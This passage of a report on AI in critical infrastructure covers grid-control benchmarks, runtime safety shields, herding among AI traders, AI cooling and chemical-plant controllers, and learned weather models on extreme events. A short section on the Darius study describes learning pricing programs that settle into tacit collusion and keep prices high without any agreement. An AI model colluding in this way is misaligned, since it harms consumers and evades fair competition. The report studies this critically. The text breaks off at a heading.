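RL2Grid has 39 basic tasks on grids of 14, 36 or 118 substations. Controllers earn reward for each step the grid survives and for spare capacity on its lines, and lose reward for overloads, energy losses and costly redispatch. The researchers tested several common algorithms, with five runs each and a limit of 48 hours' training. For switching, they mainly reported results for the easiest level, which offers 50 actions chosen because each had kept the grid running for a long time in earlier trials.

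They also tested two rules based on what human operators do. The idle rule makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. The recovery rule returns the grid to its original layout during these periods, one substation at a time. Under either rule, the learned policy makes decisions only when a line is close to overload.

The table shows the average share of the month the grid survived under PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes its policy in small steps.

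| Test grid | Switching, no added rule | Switching, idle rule | Switching, recovery rule | Redispatch, no added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, with maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% | 17% |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and random line losses | 6% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, random line losses and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

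On the three larger grids, no algorithm tested kept the grid running for more than 29 per cent of the month on average, or eight to nine days. Much of the success on the small grid came from ordinary automation. For example, survival there with another algorithm, DQN, rose from 7 to 86 per cent once the idle rule determined when the controller should take no action.

Learning controllers could do better than these figures. Some did worse than the researchers expected, and the researchers planned longer runs. The versions with added rules also completed fewer training steps in the 48 hours, because the rules take time to compute. Still, the results show that success on a 14-substation grid is a poor predictor of success on a larger one.

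Marchesini and colleagues then built safety limits into the training. One limit forbade any unmet demand or splitting of the grid, and the other capped total line overload. The constrained version of PPO maximises *J* − *λ*(*C* − *τ*), where *J* is the expected reward, *C* is the expected amount of violation, *τ* is the permitted amount and *λ* is the size of the penalty. Training raises *λ* while violations exceed *τ*.

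Marchesini and colleagues tested these constrained controllers only on the 14-substation grid, where plain PPO had done fairly well. The controllers survived poorly, still often broke their safety thresholds, and had worse overloads than the unconstrained controllers. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. A penalty of this kind also leaves every action available, so it lowers the score of a controller that overloads a line but does not stop the overload.

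### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces a controller's action when it would break a stated limit. Unlike a penalty in training, it works while the controller is running and doesn't depend on how well the controller has learned. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op. It works as follows:

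1. The controller selects an action, such as disconnecting a line.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action in place.
3. It computes the load on every line and finds the line closest to its limit, or furthest above it.
4. If that line is at or below 98 per cent of its limit, the action goes ahead.
5. If the line is above 98 per cent, the shield vetoes the action and the controller does nothing in that step.

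Malik trained controllers on a 14-substation grid and tested them with a line forced out of service. Each test lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. Over 20 tests, the plain controller survived for 50 steps on average. With a shield that vetoed about 24 actions per test, it survived for 158. A hierarchical controller, which selects broad switching goals and leaves a lower layer to carry them out, survived all 200 steps with the shield on.

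Malik says the shield guarantees safety at every step, but the results contradict this. When the plain controller ran with the shield, the highest line load in each test averaged 114 per cent of the limit. This is probably because the last step of the shield's procedure is to do nothing, which doesn't help when the loss of one line has already overloaded another. A shield that vetoes unsafe actions also needs a safe action to fall back on, and sometimes there may not be one.

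The shield also explains little of the hierarchical controller's success, because it intervened only once in every four tests. The stress tests didn't include that controller without the shield, so their results don't show how much each contributed. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain controller with no shield. The controllers could only do nothing or disconnect one line, a small part of what Grid2Op allows. The paper is therefore more useful as an illustration of how a shield works than as evidence of how much one helps. It is also an unfinished draft, with a note about replacing its figures still in the text.

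Another weakness of looking only one step ahead, which Malik acknowledges, is that an overload may take longer to develop. The shield also doesn't check what would happen if another line failed. In the earlier example of three power lines, it would have approved the scheduling program's increase in load because no line would have exceeded its limit, and the next fallen tree would still have cut off the supply. A shield could test for this by simulating the loss of each line after each proposed action, but this would require many more calculations per step.

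### When many controllers respond to the same signal

Grid2Op tests a single controller that runs a whole grid, but many automated decisions about electricity happen in homes and businesses, where each is too small to matter by itself.

Suppose a region has 100,000 home chargers for electric cars, and each draws 7 kW for one hour a night. Without the cars, demand is 1,800 MW in the evening and 1,300 MW overnight. If people plug in at random times between 17:00 and 22:00 and charging starts immediately, about 20,000 cars are charging at any moment. They add 140 MW, raising the evening peak to 1,940 MW.

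The electricity supplier then offers a cheap hour from midnight to 01:00, and every charger delays charging until then. At midnight all 100,000 switch on together, raising demand from 1,300 to 2,000 MW, which is higher than the evening peak the cheap hour was meant to relieve. Moving the cheap hour to 03:00 would only move the new peak with it.

Each charger has made the right choice for its owner. A simulation of one charger would show an extra 7 kW in a quiet hour, and a simulation of a thousand a harmless 7 MW. The problem appears only when the simulation includes all the chargers and their common signal. Simple timers would cause the same problem, and so would learned schedulers if they all predicted the same cheapest hour. The remedy is to stagger the charging. If a seventh of the chargers ran in each hour between midnight and 07:00, they would add only 100 MW at a time.

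Economists call it herding when many decision-makers make the same move because they copy one another or follow the same signal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how herding might arise among AI energy traders. In its scenario, trading programs respond to a favourable forecast by buying electricity, which raises the price. Other programs that follow price trends buy more, the trade press reports the rise, and the reports set off further buying until the price crashes.

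The researchers reasoned through this scenario but did not simulate it. It assumes a future grid with AI agents at every level. One step is doubtful because the suggested trigger is a forecast of plentiful renewable power, which would normally lower electricity prices. In support, Darius and colleagues cite a study of herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and past crises. The study makes herding plausible but provides no evidence about AI traders on a power grid.

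Darius and colleagues' scenario of tacit collusion has more direct support. One company's bidding program raises its price slightly, a rival's program learns that matching the rise is more profitable than undercutting it, and both prices stay high without an agreement. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which learning programs set prices for car charging and reached what they consider moderate collusion. In their third scenario, which adds traders that bet against trends and traders that send misleading signals, price bubbles form and burst unpredictably. They base this prediction on an analogy with other systems that combine amplifying and dampening feedback.

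### RAND's simulation of AI adoption

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) ran simulations for *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. They adapted an existing game in which some players generate electricity and others buy it for groups of consumers. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them lose when generation and consumption do not match. At each turn the program selects one player at random, and that player usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one.

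The researchers represented AI as a set of advantages and tested them one at a time. In the most important test, players with AI could consider every possible level of generation or consumption, while the others could consider only levels close to their current one. They ran the game 50 times, for 1,000 turns each, for each number of players with AI.

When only a few players had AI, total welfare rose to its highest level, though slowly with just one adopter of each type. With six, ten or twelve adopters of each type it rose faster, but more runs later fell to a much worse equilibrium and tended to stay there. Bad choices by players without AI were small enough for the next players to make up for, but a player with AI could make a very large one that the others could not correct.

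The more players adopt AI, the more likely a game is to include a ruinous choice by one of them. Suppose a player with AI makes such a choice once in every thousand turns. In a game of 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent if a tenth of the players have AI, and 63 per cent if all of them do. A trial with a few early adopters could therefore go well and still be a poor guide to what happens when everyone adopts the same technology.

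The other advantages (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option) did not produce this decline. The harm came from giving the AI a wide range of options while it still risked choosing badly, so an AI that made fewer mistakes might avoid it. Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the actions available to AI or keeping human oversight. They could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and their version has no power lines that can overload, so a fall in welfare here does not mean a blackout.

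### What a simulation can prove

A single failed run proves that a failure is possible in the simulated system. If the simulation models the relevant mechanism correctly, the failure is possible in the real system too. The earlier dispute over interdependent networks was about whether the models met that condition.

Successful runs give only limited evidence that a controller is reliable. Malik's hierarchical controller passed all 20 tests with a line out of service. If the tests were independent and typical of real conditions, a controller that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. In general, *n* runs without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.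 Those runs would still cover only conditions the simulator can generate, and no number of runs in Grid2Op could reveal a controller's weakness in handling voltage.

Exhaustive testing can give a stronger result for a limited question. RL2Grid's largest grid has 186 lines, so 186 simulations, each removing a different line, could establish that no single line loss would bring down the model grid in one particular situation. Marchesini and colleagues recommend such testing in place of random line losses. The result would not extend to other situations or to two simultaneous failures.

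Defenders of simulation reply that the model can be brought much closer to the real system. A digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with measurements from a particular real system, so a test can start from the grid's current loads and connections. Engineers can also validate a simulation against a past disturbance by entering the conditions recorded just before it, running the simulation forward and comparing the result with what happened. If the simulated voltage rises more slowly than the recorded voltage, the model is wrong or incomplete.

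Both methods narrow the gap, but they depend on good data. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) identify the quality of grid models as a current obstacle to training controllers on digital twins. A twin of the Spanish grid, for example, would have lacked data on most rooftop solar systems, because the grid operator could not observe them.

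Comparing a digital twin with past events also tests only how well it models the mechanisms that caused those events. Before April 2025, a twin could have reproduced every earlier European blackout and still been wrong about the next one, because none had resulted from excess voltage. A twin that modelled the voltage inside power plants might have done better than the operators' calculations, but someone would first have had to decide that this voltage was important enough to model.

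### How grid operators use AI today

People still run the control rooms of transmission grids, even though learned controllers already operate some real cooling and chemical plants. Stewart and colleagues report that grid operators use AI to forecast supply and demand, monitor lines and locate faults. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage reports, links them to other grid data and explains the likely effects in plain language, leaving the decisions to human operators.

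ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, similarly describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for its control room staff in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning to help plan new grid connections. A poor connection plan could weaken a grid for years, but engineers have time to check it before construction begins.

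In some local networks, AI takes action as well as giving advice. Stewart and colleagues describe a system in Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, then reroutes power or sends out repair crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. That figure includes outages prevented by automatic rerouting, which conventional switches can do without AI, so we can't tell from it how much the learned model contributed.

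*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to help manage grids and support operators in real time. PJM, the largest American grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026, as described in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

Keeping AI in an advisory role lets a person reject a bad recommendation, but it does not make the advice traceable. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without a record of this, investigators might be unable to tell after a blackout whether an operator had followed a model's bad advice or made the mistake independently.

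## AI control of cooling plants and chemical plants

Grid operators mostly keep AI in an advisory role, but the operators of some cooling and chemical plants have let it control physical equipment for years. The best-documented examples are Google's data-centre cooling and a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built, sold or used the systems.

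### From advice to direct control at Google

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which a cooling plant must carry outdoors. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for cooling plants, and staff decided whether to follow them. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the system cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found them too laborious to carry out by hand.

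In August 2018 Google announced that its AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then picks whichever combination within its safety limits has the lowest predicted energy use.

At launch, energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent lower than before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent lower. Google compared these figures with past performance, not with a conventional controller running over the same period, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the gain. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine still called the system the industry's most visible use of machine learning, but it quoted savings figures from 2016.

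### Live tests in two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to run a better-controlled comparison. They tested a similar controller on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both places, chilled water picks up heat from the buildings. Refrigeration machines called chillers move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors, mainly by evaporation.

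The AI and Trane's conventional controller, which follows rules written by engineers, ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the AI, the campus plant used 9 per cent less energy and the plant in the mixed-use complex used 13 per cent less. Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so savings against a typical plant might be larger. But the AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, and the tests took place between the coolest and warmest parts of the year.

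*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, the reward-driven method used in the simulated grids, although Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to Google's. Whether Google's system qualifies makes little difference here, because both controllers choose the settings their networks predict will use the least energy.

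### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. The one at Yokkaichi in Japan produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, because steam has to make up any shortfall. Rain or snow can upset this balance. Conventional automation could not maintain it, so operators set the valves by hand.

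The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning controller on a simulation of the plant and checked its behaviour against past records and live data. Operators at first entered its proposed valve settings themselves. The controller then ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had used under manual control. That figure covers one task on one column.

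Yokogawa also reported that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. But Yokogawa's later *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version replaced the model after the shutdown. The year of operation is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a trained controller can keep working when its plant changes.

The later account describes the controller as a routine part of operations. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI controllers run the removal of acid gases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. Direct control by AI still seems unusual. The American cybersecurity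 agency CISA and eight partner agencies list typical industrial uses of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and most involve detecting faults, predicting maintenance needs or advising operators.

| Deployment | AI decides | Ordinary automation decides | People decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Which settings to recommend | How to reach the chosen settings | Whether to follow the advice |
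| Google, 2018 | Cooling settings, every five minutes | Whether the settings pass the local checks | Safety limits; when to leave AI control |
| Commercial buildings | Temperatures, flows, and numbers of pumps and towers | How many chillers run; when to take back control | Safety limits; when to switch the AI on or off |
| Yokkaichi | Positions of two valves | Most other control; interlocks and emergency shutdown | When to stop the AI; valve settings if it stops |

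### Limits on what the controller can do

All these controllers choose from a limited set of actions. In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, the AI system could adjust twelve settings, each within a fixed range, such as 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) for the water leaving a chiller. The Yokkaichi controller adjusts only two valves. Google kept its system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result.

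Google's controller also checks each action against a list of safety limits drawn up by data-centre staff, and the local control system then checks it against its own list. This catches faulty instructions from the cloud, but not hazards missing from both lists. Luo and colleagues used 59 limits on settings, which software can enforce with certainty, and 24 on measurements such as water temperature, which it can enforce only as well as it can predict them. Building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely. Some of the limits conflicted, and staff could detect the mistake because it left the controller with no permitted action, but a missing limit would not have been exposed in this way.

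To avoid actions with uncertain effects, Luo and colleagues had ten neural networks make each prediction. An action passes if *μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*, where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the spread of the networks' predictions and *u* is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a spread of 0.3°F passes, because the sum is 44.9°F. An action with a lower average of 44.4°F but a spread of 0.8°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F.

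This check works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. All ten learned from the same data, so they could all make the same bad prediction, which would be a common-cause failure. In about 5 per cent of its decisions, or some 14 a day, the controller also favours actions whose energy use is uncertain, so that it can learn from them. These actions must still pass the check on limits.

If the AI finds no permitted action or breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, the building's conventional controller takes over. Staff can also switch the AI off at any time. Google's system has a similar fallback, designed to take over without sudden changes.

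The fallback at Yokkaichi is less straightforward because it depends on manual skill. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which meant setting the two valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't do it. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. The fallback will therefore stay dependable only if operators keep practising the valve control that the AI has taken over.

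### A separate system that can shut the plant down

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical and computer-based protection, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. A safety function under these standards brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. For example, a sensor might trigger a feed valve to close when the liquid in a tank rises too high. Such protection measures the plant itself and acts regardless of what the controller is doing, whereas a runtime shield checks the actions a controller proposes.

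The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, explains why engineers normally keep the safety system separate from the everyday control system. A fault in the control system is less likely to disable the safety system too. Engineers change the control software far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without affecting the safety system. They can also test the safety system on its own. Separation also makes it harder for an intruder in one system to reach the other. Full separation means separate sensors, valves, wiring and computers, but some newer designs put both systems on one network or even in one computer.

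Separating the shutdown system from the AI controller is especially useful when the controller keeps learning. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their model every day. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) warns that continued learning undermines earlier tests because the controller's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. A shutdown system without AI doesn't depend on those tests. The report covers both this arrangement and the use of AI inside safety functions.

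According to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, TR 5469 offers guidance, while its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI. TS 22440 was still in development in 2026. The comment period on a draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April that year.

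Even with a separate shutdown system, a plant's safety depends on how reliable its controller is. Under HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, a company may not assume that an ordinary control system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If each failure requires a shutdown system to act, and that system fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together about once in 11,000 years. If a learned controller pushed the plant to its limit once a year, the same shutdown system would fail to protect the plant about once in 1,000 years. The result would be about the same if the controller failed only once in 11 years but one in a hundred of those failures came from a faulty sensor that both systems shared.

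Stopping can also be unsafe. Servers go on producing heat when their cooling stops, so a data centre needs a fallback that keeps cooling them. HSE notes that active protection, such as emergency cooling, depends heavily on power and other utilities. At a chemical plant, a shutdown can protect a column but cut off supplies to the next process, much as the relays in the Iberian blackout protected each power plant but made conditions worse for its neighbours.

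### Why the effects are easier to predict

A cooling plant has few links to the outside. It takes in electricity and water, and moves heat from a building to the outdoor air. Demand for cooling is fairly steady in Google's data centres, which makes them an easier case than commercial buildings, where demand changes as people come and go.

Measurements also arrive quickly. Luo and colleagues' controller predicted energy use and temperatures over the next 15 minutes, so its operators could soon check its predictions. By contrast, a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default.

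Engineers can also check a model against well-understood physics. TR 5469 says that a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs makes it easier to show that a model meets safety requirements. Luo and colleagues needed this kind of check because their early models often ignored the controller's actions. The conventional controller had rarely varied some settings, so a model could predict energy use accurately from conditions such as weather and load alone. Such a model had a good error score but was useless for choosing an action, because it predicted the same energy use whatever the controller did.

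The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with several dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as two chillers using more energy than one when the load is light. They then cut the model's sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and trained it only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

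Finally, most of the controller's actions are reversible. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes and can be undone just as fast. Starting or stopping a chiller has longer-lasting effects, because the machine must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to set how many chillers run. They also kept the AI from choosing the order in which chillers run, since that affects how evenly the machines are used over several weeks. The AI's effects were predictable partly because the researchers gave it only decisions with easily predicted effects.

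### Documented surprises

None of these accounts reports an accident or any damage outside a plant. The companies had little reason to publicise failures, though, and a year without problems on one column is weak evidence against a fault that occurs once in ten years.

Most of the reported surprises were useful. A Google operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. At first the operators evidently could not tell from the controller's actions whether it was working properly, although Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among its benefits.

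Luo and colleagues' controller compensated for a badly calibrated sensor. The water supplied to the building had to stay at or below 45°F, and warmer water saved energy. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the supply pipe, so the AI set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and kept the supply reading at the 45°F limit. But if a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F above the limit until the controller adjusted. A routine repair can thus cause a distribution shift, which the technician in this case would have had no reason to expect.

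### Effects outside the plant

The reward in Luo and colleagues' tests counted only energy, and they did not report water use. Suppose a building needs 2,800 kW of cooling and its chillers add 500 kW of heat. If the cooling towers remove all this heat by evaporation, they use nearly 5,000 litres of water an hour. Cutting the chillers' electricity use by a tenth saves 50 kW but only about 75 litres an hour, or 1.5 per cent of the water. Saving energy can also conflict with saving water, because dry cooling uses less water but usually needs more electricity. An AI that could choose between dry cooling and evaporation, and was rewarded only for saving energy, would tend to choose evaporation even during a drought.

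The reward also gives a unit of electricity the same weight at every hour. The AI's percentage savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy loads, when air conditioning tends to put the most strain on a grid, so a grid planner shouldn't assume that the average saving will be available at the summer peak. Adding electricity prices to the reward could help, but many buildings responding to the same price might create a new peak, as the home chargers did in the earlier example.

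Wear on equipment takes longer to appear. The rule on switching chillers prevents one obvious form of damage, but dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years. A three-month test could not show whether the AI makes equipment wear out sooner, especially because both controllers used the same machines on alternate days.

At Yokkaichi, the controller saves steam by relying more on waste heat. If that heat comes from another process on the site, the saving ties the two processes more closely together, and the column will need extra steam whenever the other process slows down. The column's butadiene supplies a plant that makes synthetic rubber, where staff hope to use the same kind of AI. Each controller's actions could then disturb the other's process, even if both had worked well alone. The Fadhili controllers already work together, but Yokogawa's announcement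 gives no details of what the others do if one fails.

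## AI weather forecasts and extremes outside the training record

A cooling controller can check its predictions within minutes and reverse most of its actions. A weather model's forecasts are checked daily, but extreme storms and heatwaves are rare, so the forecasts that matter most are seldom tested. A warming climate also keeps producing conditions absent from the model's training data.

### Physical and learned forecasts

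A physical forecast model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture, one short step at a time. The equations are the same on a mild day and on the hottest day ever recorded. A learned model has no such equations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, often six, from its current state. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and each step after the first starts from the model's own previous output.

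Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it. Most also start each forecast from an analysis, which is a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes its ongoing tests of forecasts made directly from observations.

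Learned models can also predict physically impossible values, such as negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a final layer that keeps these outputs within physical limits.

ECMWF has run its learned model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF says the ensemble is over ten times as fast as the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It still runs the physical model alongside AIFS. The American weather agency NOAA introduced its own learned models in December 2025, including a hybrid ensemble that combines learned and physical forecasts. NOAA still invests in physical modelling, and in November 2026 it launched a new regional model for North America (CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting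 hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026)).

### How a forecast error spreads

The AI in these systems produces a forecast but takes no action. Ordinary software may use the forecast to estimate river flows or electricity demand, and people usually decide whether to open a dam's gates, buy reserve power or order an evacuation. ECMWF (2026) reports that AIFS forecasts already feed into the European and global flood-forecasting services.

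Suppose each extra degree in a heatwave raises electricity demand by 800 MW. A forecast that is 3°C too low then leaves the grid operator 2,400 MW short. The operator could buy power from its neighbours, but they may be in the same heatwave and have planned with the same forecast.

Evacuations need several days' notice of where a cyclone will strike and how strong it will be. People stay in the cyclone's path if the forecast understates its strength, but if the forecast overstates it, they crowd the roads unnecessarily and may ignore the next warning.

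### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. The study used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a learned model that takes little enough compute to retrain many times.

Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly every sample with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. For a control set of the same size, they kept all the strong storms and removed other samples at random. A third set left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these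 four sets and five on the full data.

The models then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Models trained on the full data or the control set predicted the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

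The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because all these models did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones. A forecaster would have seen a plausible storm of moderate strength on the correct path.

Models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there, because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Training on strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because those storms work by different physics. A model's success with an extreme event therefore depends on whether its training data contain a comparable one, even from another place. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the weakness, but they tested only FourCastNet.

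### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested existing models on events beyond the local record. The records were the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each land cell on a global grid and each calendar month. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counting each cell and time separately.

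They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models also predicted too few of these events, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang described this to the University of Geneva as an "implicit ceiling".

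The three learned models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they shared training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems.

Critics of the study point out that these models learn to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 38°C and 42°C are equally likely and the local record is 41°C. A model minimises its expected squared error by forecasting 40°C, so it never predicts a record and is 2°C too low whenever one occurs. This would happen even if the model could represent 42°C accurately.

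Averaging can explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it does not by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. If 38°C and 42°C were equally likely, a single physical run that landed on one or the other at random would predict the right number of records. But its root-mean-square error on the 42°C days would be 2.8°C, compared with 2°C for a model that always predicted the 40°C average.

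The choice of reference data may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) scored all the 2020 forecasts against each dataset in turn. For two-day forecasts of temperature records, the learned models had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. HRES kept its advantage in forecasting the strength of record winds, so the evidence of a ceiling is better for wind than for temperature.

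### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

Learned ensembles avoid the averaging problem because some of their members can predict a record even when the average doesn't. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. In three-day forecasts of whether a heat record would be broken, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble, and an operational version of Google's GenCast scored 21 per cent better.

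Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction cut the physical ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse overall than the learned ones. The learned ensembles also scored better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were hotter than every ensemble member.

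Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles in the same year and found that all four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. Results for wind were mixed. In two-day heat forecasts, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain came from fewer false alarms, in cases where no record was broken. Where a record was broken, its forecasts were 3 per cent worse than the physical ensemble's. Fewer false alarms save money and keep the public's trust, but they don't improve warnings of the heatwaves that do occur.

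Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that the learned models still underestimated peak winds. An evacuation planner might therefore rely on them more for where to evacuate than for how strong a storm to prepare for.

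None of these studies repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. A July temperature that would be a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, as Zhang and colleagues mention, possibly because its training data included similar rainfall elsewhere. Learned ensembles now forecast local heat records well, but their ability to forecast an event with no counterpart anywhere in the training data remains largely untested.

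One remedy is to add such events to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona of 2022 until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Emergency planners could also use such storms in exercises. Another remedy is to combine physical and learned models, and ECMWF is working on learned corrections to its physical forecasts.

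### A reservoir and a record storm

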